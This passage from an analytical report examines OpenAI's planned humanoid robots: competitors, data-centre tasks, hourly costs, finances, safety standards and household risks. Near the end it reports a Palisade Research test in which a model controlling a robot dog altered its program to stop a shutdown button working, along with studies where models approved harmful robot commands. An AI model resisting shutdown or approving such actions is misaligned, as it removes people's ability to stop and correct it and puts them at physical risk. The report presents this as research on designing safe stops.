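| AgiBot | 8,400 to 9,700 | Varies across three product lines | Longcheer Technology, Joyson Electronics | Jobs on electronics and car-parts lines; amount of human help unclear |
| Unitree | 5,900 to over 7,000 | G1 from $16,000 at launch | Mainly universities and laboratories | Walking, running and rehearsed routines; buyers add their own software |
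| Figure | 650 at most | Not public | BMW | Loading sheet metal at a BMW plant; household chores in the company's own tests |
| 1X | 650 at most | NEO: $20,000, or $499 a month | Households; EQT's companies | Simple household tasks, with remote operators for harder ones |
| XPeng | 650 at most | Not public | Baosteel, as a partner for trials | Walking demonstrations; guiding visitors and factory inspection planned |
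| Boston Dynamics | 650 at most | Not public | Hyundai, Google DeepMind | Sorting car parts in a trial at a Hyundai plant |
| Agility | 650 at most | Not public | GXO, Schaeffler | Moving plastic boxes in a GXO warehouse |

Unitree and AgiBot ship the most humanoids, but they have not shown the most useful work. Unitree sells a cheap, agile body to researchers who develop the robot's intelligence themselves. AgiBot is further into industry, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) puts its share of the world market at 35 percent, but much of that volume is small robots for shows and reception desks. Agility's two-legged Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes for the logistics company GXO by November 2025. Although the job is narrow and the floor is flat, this is one of the clearest cases of a humanoid repeating paid work for months.

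Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Their success rate in unfamiliar homes was 56 percent, which shows how much harder it is for robots to work away from a fixed workstation. A customer who tried a household robot in China told Fortune (2026) that watching it sort shoes was "amazing", but the robot came with a human cleaner, and she found it inefficient and too big for a small home.

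The American companies may take years to catch up in volume. IDC (2026) does not expect US humanoid makers to reach mass production before the end of 2028, about a year later than Musk's schedule. It says that even those that make much of their own hardware depend on China for motors, batteries and rare earth materials. But forecasts in this market change quickly. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted worldwide shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, and by September IDC had raised that to more than 750,000. At full speed, Tesla's first production line alone would exceed the new figure.

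### What OpenAI would bring and what it lacks

OpenAI's main asset is one of the world's best general-purpose models, along with control over how the next one is trained. AgiBot, Unitree, 1X and Agility have nothing comparable. They can pay to use such a model, but they can't choose to train its successor more on grip or balance. If the hard part of building a household robot is getting it to work out what a person wants and recover when a plan fails, OpenAI starts with an advantage over all four.

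The advantage is smaller against Tesla and Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics works with Google DeepMind, and Tesla can draw on Grok, the model from xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In early December the two companies showed "Groktimus", which combines Grok with the vision technology from Tesla's cars and robots and controls a computer in real time. It played a video game in the demonstration, which *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes as a step towards general control of Optimus. Playing a game requires fast reactions to moving images, which Astra lacks, but it doesn't test physical contact, such as a finger touching an egg.

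American regulation could also help OpenAI. TechRepublic reports that new foreign-made advanced robots generally can't get the radio authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Models that already have it can stay on the market, and regulators may grant conditional approvals, so the rule slows the Chinese companies but doesn't exclude them. It would protect OpenAI only if OpenAI built its robot in America, and it wouldn't protect OpenAI from Tesla or Figure.

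The established makers have experience and production capacity that are harder to acquire by training a better model. Customers have worn out, returned and complained about their robots, and their engineers have traced the faults. AgiBot and Unitree have suppliers and assembly lines that already deliver more than a thousand robots a month. Agility and Figure know what warehouse and car plant operators require before they let a robot near their staff.

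OpenAI's rivals may soon have far more robot data as well. If Tesla builds 10,000 robots for its academy and each practises for ten hours a day, they will produce 100,000 hours of experience daily, about as much as OpenAI's 100 operators could usefully record in a year. Most of Tesla's hours would be trial and error rather than skilled demonstrations, and collecting them would require robot hands that last longer than a month. OpenAI would need either its own fleet or a model that learns from much less practice, and Astra's weakness at delicate contact suggests that OpenAI needs the fleet.

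## Where the robots would work first, what they would cost and how safe they must be

OpenAI may not need outside customers for its first fleet, because it is learning to build its own data centres and could use the robots there. On 31 May 2026, in a post on X advertising robotics jobs, Altman said that the robots would support skilled workers who build infrastructure in the short term, and that personal robots for everyone would come later (Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*).

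By the autumn Altman had added manufacturing to the plan. He discussed it on 29 October on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres*, quotes him as saying that self-replicating data centres were "within grasp". AI would control robots that run chip factories, make turbines or solar panels, and build the data centres. The new data centres could then run more AI, which could control more robots.

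Collison asked whether permits and parts, not labour, were holding data centres back. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". His answer doesn't address permits, which robots can't speed up. The savings on labour may also be modest. If site labour made up a tenth of a data centre's cost, robots that did all of it for free would save only 10 percent. They would be worth more if they got the building finished sooner, because the expensive chips earn nothing until they are running.

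Mossalgue cautioned in September that the sequence was not a confirmed product roadmap. It is still sensible, because a company that uses its own robots doesn't have to set a price, honour a warranty or persuade customers to put up with breakdowns. It can also keep the public out of the building and train everyone who works near the machines. But OpenAI could keep using robots that cost more than the workers they assist, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

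### Which jobs would suit a humanoid

Ginzburg reports that OpenAI plans to use its first robots to set up facilities and to run data centres. A finished data centre has steady lighting and long rows of nearly identical racks, while the layout of a building site changes every day.

| Task | In the humanoid's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking servers and sliding them into racks | Racks and tools already suit human height and reach | Heavy loads, and a dropped server may cost more than the robot |
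| Plugging in network cables | Software can report at once whether a connection works | Tight fits and flexible cables |
| Replacing failed drives and fans | Standard parts, and failures at all hours | Not enough of this work in one place to keep a robot busy |
| Loading parts into a factory machine | The same movement all day | A fixed robot arm is usually faster and cheaper |
| Carrying boxes between workstations | Works in aisles and at shelves designed for people | Wheeled robots and conveyors can do much of it |
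| Pulling cable on a building site | Too varied for most specialised machines | Dust, uneven ground and other trades at work nearby |

If the robot holds a 20-kilogram server in both hands, 40 centimetres in front of its shoulders, each shoulder must supply about 55 newton metres to start lifting it. That is close to the torque that one arm needed for the bag of rice, and a humanoid with good actuators could supply it. The robot could not carry a fully loaded rack of AI servers, which can weigh more than a tonne, so the data centre would still need a powered trolley.

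Cables would be harder. In Google DeepMind's tests, a two-fingered gripper completed a precise insertion 89.6 percent of the time. At that rate, a robot making eight connections on a server would get them all right at the first attempt only 42 percent of the time. But a bad connection in a data centre is easy to detect, and the robot could pull the plug out and try again. Jobs that can be checked automatically like this are good first jobs for an unreliable robot.

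Factory work is also hard on robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception, and that continuous operation puts heavy demands on cooling and component life. In June 2026, China's industry ministry and its regulator of state-owned companies started a programme to get humanoids into regular use in representative workplaces by the end of the year, and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. OpenAI will be able to learn from the results before it deploys its own robots.

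### The cost of an hour's work

A robot's price says little about what its work costs. A better measure is the cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour:

cost = (P / L + S + M) / v

Here P is the purchase price, L the number of hours the robot works before its owner replaces it, S the hourly cost of supervision, M the hourly cost of repairs and energy, and v the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

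In a hypothetical example, a robot costs $60,000 and works for 10,000 hours, which comes to $6 an hour. Supervision adds $8, and repairs and energy add $3, for a total of $17 an hour. If the robot works at half human speed, it needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs $34.

Speed affects the cost most in this example. The cost per human-equivalent hour would fall to $17 at full human speed and rise to $68 at quarter speed. Halving the purchase price would save only $6, and even a free robot would cost $22. A robot that draws 500 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so nearly all of M is repairs.

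The supervision cost depends on how often a supervisor has to intervene. If a supervisor costs $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and each intervention takes two minutes, each one costs $1.33. The original $8 covers six interventions an hour.

| Interventions per hour | Supervision per hour | Total per running hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $9 | $18 |
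| 1 | $1.33 | $10.33 | $21 |
| 6 | $8 | $17 | $34 |
| 15 | $20 | $29 | $58 |
| 30 (a person in control all the time) | $40 | $49 | $98 |

If the worker the robot replaces also costs $40 an hour, the robot saves money as long as it needs help no more than about eight times an hour. If the worker costs $25 an hour, the limit is between two and three times. The bottom row shows the cost of full teleoperation, which makes economic sense only where sending a person would be dangerous or very expensive, or where the recordings are worth paying for as training data.

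The table understates the robot's cost because it assumes that help arrives immediately. At six interventions an hour, each robot takes up 12 minutes of the supervisor's time, so five robots would fill the whole hour. Two would often need help at once, and one would have to wait. An employer would more likely give each supervisor three or four robots, which would raise the cost to between $38 and $45. If every intervention began with a three-minute wait, the robot would lose 18 minutes an hour and the original $34 would become $49.

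The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model in a data centre. In Nvidia's simulated tests, Astra cost $1.96 per task when it controlled the robot directly. At ten such tasks an hour, the model alone would cost $19.60 an hour, which is more than all the robot's other costs combined and would raise the $34 to about $73. A smaller model on board, or a program that Astra writes once and the robot reuses, would avoid most of this cost.

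### What real prices and pilots imply

The next table applies the same formula to some of the published prices, again assuming $11 an hour for supervision and repairs and half-speed work. The prices date from 2024 to January 2026, and Tesla's is one it only hopes to reach.

| Robot | Price | Cost if it works 10,000 hours | Cost if it works 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $16,000 | $25 | $38 |
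| 1X NEO | $20,000 | $26 | $42 |
| Tesla Optimus, top of Musk's hoped-for range | $30,000 | $28 | $52 |
| The invented robot | $60,000 | $34 | $82 |

A nearly fourfold difference in robot price changes the cost of the work by only $9 an hour if the robots last, but it matters a great deal if they wear out quickly. The prices don't come with evidence that the robots can do a paid job at half human speed, so the table shows what the work could cost if they can.

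There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots last in use. Figure says its robots at BMW ran for a total of about 1,250 hours over 11 months. It then retired them in favour of a newer model, not because they had worn out. But a robot that becomes obsolete costs its owner as much as one that breaks. A $60,000 robot that worked for only 1,250 hours would cost $118 per human-equivalent hour.

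In the laundry pilot that Physical Intelligence ran with Weave Robotics, the robot worked by itself 92 percent of the time. A supervisor costing $40 an hour would therefore add $3.20 for each hour the robot ran, provided the supervisor could spend the rest of the time on other robots. Using $3.20 instead of $8 lowers the hypothetical robot's cost from $34 to about $24. This is one of the more encouraging results for OpenAI, although laundry in a business is a single task in a familiar place.

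In Physical Intelligence's warehouse trial, the robot packed 165 items an hour, so we can calculate a cost per item without guessing how fast a person would work. At the hypothetical robot's running cost of $17 an hour, each item costs about 10 cents. A worker who costs $25 an hour would have to pack about 243 items an hour to match that, and a buyer could check in an afternoon whether their workers do. The published result doesn't include the robot's cost or how often people had to help it.

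Mossalgue suggests similar measures for anyone considering an OpenAI robot for infrastructure work: which jobs it completes, how often a person intervenes, and how much useful work it does between interruptions. OpenAI could publish all of these measures for its own data centres before selling any robots.

### Whether OpenAI can afford to wait

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times what it was a year earlier, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but revenue grew faster, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

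The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion. Neither figure measures how much cash left the company, because accountants record some costs before or after they are paid. Cash is the more urgent measure for a company that has to raise money, and OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of it in 2026.

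Investors have become harder to convince. OpenAI cut its fundraising goal from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Altman had told Shontell in September that a listing would be "ill-timed" while people were so worried about AI safety.

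A demonstration robot would barely affect these totals. Suppose the programme costs $500 million a year, enough to pay for several hundred well-paid engineers and many prototypes. OpenAI spends that much cash in about four days at its rate of $45 billion a year. A factory would be a much bigger commitment, as would thousands of robots that earned nothing while they collected data. OpenAI's finances are therefore a far greater risk to volume production than to the 2027 demonstration.

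Management's priorities are a more immediate threat. In a memo on 3 December, Brockman told staff that OpenAI's most important measure was now "time-discounted revenue", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. This measure counts a dollar for less the longer it takes to arrive. Brockman also asked staff to plan about six months ahead instead of two years. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below target.

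A humanoid does badly on this measure. If OpenAI moved at Tesla's pace, its first sales would come in the second half of 2032. OpenAI has not disclosed its discount rate, but at a made-up rate of 30 percent a year, a dollar earned five and a half years from now is worth about 24 cents today. Brockman said that OpenAI would still make long-term bets, such as drug development, but Constantin's account of the memo doesn't mention robots. Since November, the robot's hardware engineers have worked in Brockman's part of the company.

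Altman's instruction to drop "side quests" is limited evidence against the robot, because Shao dates it to 2025, before Altman committed OpenAI to a humanoid. He evidently did not consider the robot a side quest in September 2026. Using the first robots to build data centres also gives him an answer to Brockman's test, because cheaper or faster construction would help the main business even if OpenAI sold no robots. But the robots would have to do useful work soon on building sites, which are among the harder places to start.

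### Why an emergency stop is not enough

Most industrial machines have a red button that cuts the power. When someone presses it, a robot arm bolted to the floor brakes and stays where it is, but a legged robot may fall over.

A person-sized robot that loses power while leaning by one degree will hit the ground in less than two seconds. If it is 1.7 metres tall and topples like a rigid pole, its head will land at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. If its knees fold, it may land more gently, but the direction of the fall is hard to predict. It could also be carrying something dangerous, such as a pan of hot water.

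Engineers can design a slower stop, in which the robot puts down its load, kneels or sits, and only then cuts the power. This works well when the fault is in the model that plans the task. It may fail when the fault is in the balance controller or a leg, because the robot needs both to kneel. A robot therefore needs several kinds of stop and a reliable way to choose between them. It also helps to have a separate safety computer, reserve battery power, and speed and force limits that the main model cannot change.

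The simplest way to protect people from a falling robot is to keep them away from it. A 1.7-metre robot can fall on anyone within at least 1.7 metres, so people would have to stay out of a circle of about nine square metres. A factory can paint that circle on the floor and stop the robot when someone enters it. In a kitchen three metres square, the circle would leave almost no room for people.

A wheeled base that can stand without power avoids most of the problem, which is a strong reason to put OpenAI's first working robots on wheels.

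### The standards in force and in draft

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for robots that have to balance. Three existing standards leave a gap, as ISO explained in its proposal, and a two-legged robot in a factory falls outside all of them. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes self-balancing machines. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not those used in industry.

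The new standard is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026, ISO's page for it listed it as a committee draft, the stage at which national experts comment on the text. It must still go through a wider vote and a final approval. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. On that schedule, ISO would publish the standard around the middle of 2028, after OpenAI's planned demonstration. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

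Even when it is finished, ISO 25785-1 will cover only part of what OpenAI wants to do. It applies to workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and it excludes robots in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so a humanoid would be covered when walking by itself but not while a person was steering it remotely, although it could fall on somebody in either case. ISO plans a second part on installing such robots safely in a particular workplace.

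The main safety standard for robots in homes and shops is ISO 13482. A revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition and was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. ISO's summary of the revision does not mention robots that need power to stay upright. Prather, of the standards organisation ASTM, argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook loss of balance, untrained users and the emotional influence a humanlike machine can have. All of these would matter more in a home than in a factory.

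| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of moving around | In force |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026; publication due around mid-2028 |
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Personal care robots | In force |
| ISO 13482, revised edition | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Final draft in June 2026 |

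China is moving faster, but what it has so far looks more like a framework than a finished set of rules. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* calls it the only country with a complete national standard for humanoids, HEIS 2026, and says that this standard certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workplace. But Xinhua reports that in August China's industry ministry was still proposing to write at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects such as testing, safety and how to grade a robot's abilities. On 3 December the state news site China.com.cn reported that the country also planned a standard on the ethical design of humanoids.

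The delay in setting standards also costs buyers money. A market analysis in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* lists the lack of regulations and standards as one of the most common barriers to large-scale use of humanoids. Until standards exist, a company that deploys a two-legged robot bears the risk of injuries and damage if the robot falls. OpenAI can accept that risk in its own buildings more easily than it can ask customers to accept it in theirs.

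Research has a similar imbalance. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, softening joints and coping with falls. Far fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or the robots' social effects. A household robot needs all of these addressed together, because a hacker who got into its software would control a machine that can move around the house and pick things up.

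### Why homes are harder

A warehouse manager can choose who goes near a robot, but a parent can't always stop a toddler from running up to one, hanging on its arm or putting a finger into its elbow. Children are also shorter than the adults in most training recordings, so a robot carrying a laundry basket is more likely to miss them with its cameras. An older person may lean on the robot for support, which its makers didn't design its balance controller to handle.

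Rooms vary too. Rugs slide, pets lie on the stairs and families keep their knives in different places. Helix 2.5 completed 56 percent of its household tasks in homes it had never entered. If each failed attempt took as long as a success and achieved nothing, an hour of successful work would cost about $61 instead of $34. Failures that cause damage, such as leaving a hot pan on a plastic worktop, cost far more than those the robot can simply retry, such as dropping a towel.

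The safety target also has to be much stricter when a company sells many robots. Suppose a robot causes one serious injury in every 100,000 hours of work, and each household uses its robot for two hours a day. A million households would then have 7,300 serious injuries a year, even though any one household could expect an injury only once in 137 years.

To be 95 percent confident that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours, a company needs about 300,000 hours of testing without one. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would take a little over six months, and the developers could not make any major change to the robots or their software during that time. OpenAI updates its models far more often than that, so it would need either to repeat the testing after each update or to keep the parts responsible for safety separate and unchanged.

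A household robot raises privacy problems even when nothing goes wrong, because it needs cameras and carries them into bedrooms and bathrooms. When it gets stuck, a remote operator may have to look through those cameras to help. The intervention rate therefore affects privacy as well as cost. If a robot worked two hours a day and needed one intervention an hour, a stranger could see inside the house 14 times a week.

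1X, which uses remote operators for NEO's harder tasks, has said owners must approve a session before an operator connects. It has also promised to blur people in the images and let owners mark areas the robot must not enter. These measures help the owner, but visitors, cleaners and children have not agreed to be watched. Blurring may also hide what the operator most needs to see, such as a hand close to the robot's gripper.

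OpenAI would have a further conflict of interest, since one reason to build its own robots is to get recordings of them at work. Recordings of failures in cluttered homes would be the most useful for training, but would also reveal the most about the people living there. OpenAI could process the images on the robot and delete them unless the owner chose to share them, but it would then collect less of the data it lacks. Starting in data centres would only postpone this choice.

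### Whether models avoid dangerous actions

A robot that runs on a general-purpose model also has to recognise dangerous instructions. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) tested whether several language models would approve various commands for a robot. Every model approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm, and most approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The tests used only text, without a robot, and some of the models were already old.

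A robot can also cause harm while carrying out an innocent request. *IS-Bench* (2025) had models carry out simulated household chores with hidden risks, across 161 scenes. A robot that is cooking, for example, has to turn off the stove at the right moment. The leading models of the time often overlooked these risks. Prompting them to think about safety first made them behave more safely, but they completed fewer chores. A cautious household robot may therefore be slower or less useful, which raises its cost per hour.

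Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, also released in 2025, used hospital reports of real injuries to test whether models could tell desirable robot behaviour from undesirable. The best result, using written rules that a program had generated from such examples, agreed with human judgement 84.3 percent of the time. That was better than with no rules, but it still leaves roughly one disagreement in six, far too many for a robot that makes hundreds of decisions a day.

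In early 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, connected the model Grok 4 to a robot dog and gave it a patrol task in a room with a large button that shut the robot down. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot, the model detected a person pressing the button and changed the program to prevent the shutdown. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so more often, though not every time in simulation. An emergency stop must therefore act directly on the motors or on a separate safety computer, where the model cannot alter it.

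All of these tests came before GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well do better, particularly at refusing plainly harmful requests. Better judgement would not remove the physical risk, however, because a model can avoid only the dangers it notices. A robot that misjudges the position of a child's hand, as Astra misjudged the egg in Galbot's tests, will still close its gripper. People could also misuse a robot deliberately, so its limits on force, speed and movement should hold whatever the model decides.

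OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety policy for its robots. In statements Shao reported in November, the company repeated its commitment to general-purpose robots but did not explain how it would make them safe. It was advertising for a lead robotics safety engineer in August and again on 23 November, so it evidently plans to work on safety. A useful policy would need to specify, before a robot leaves the laboratory, how much force it may use near people, how it stops, who may see through its cameras, and which injuries and near misses OpenAI will report.
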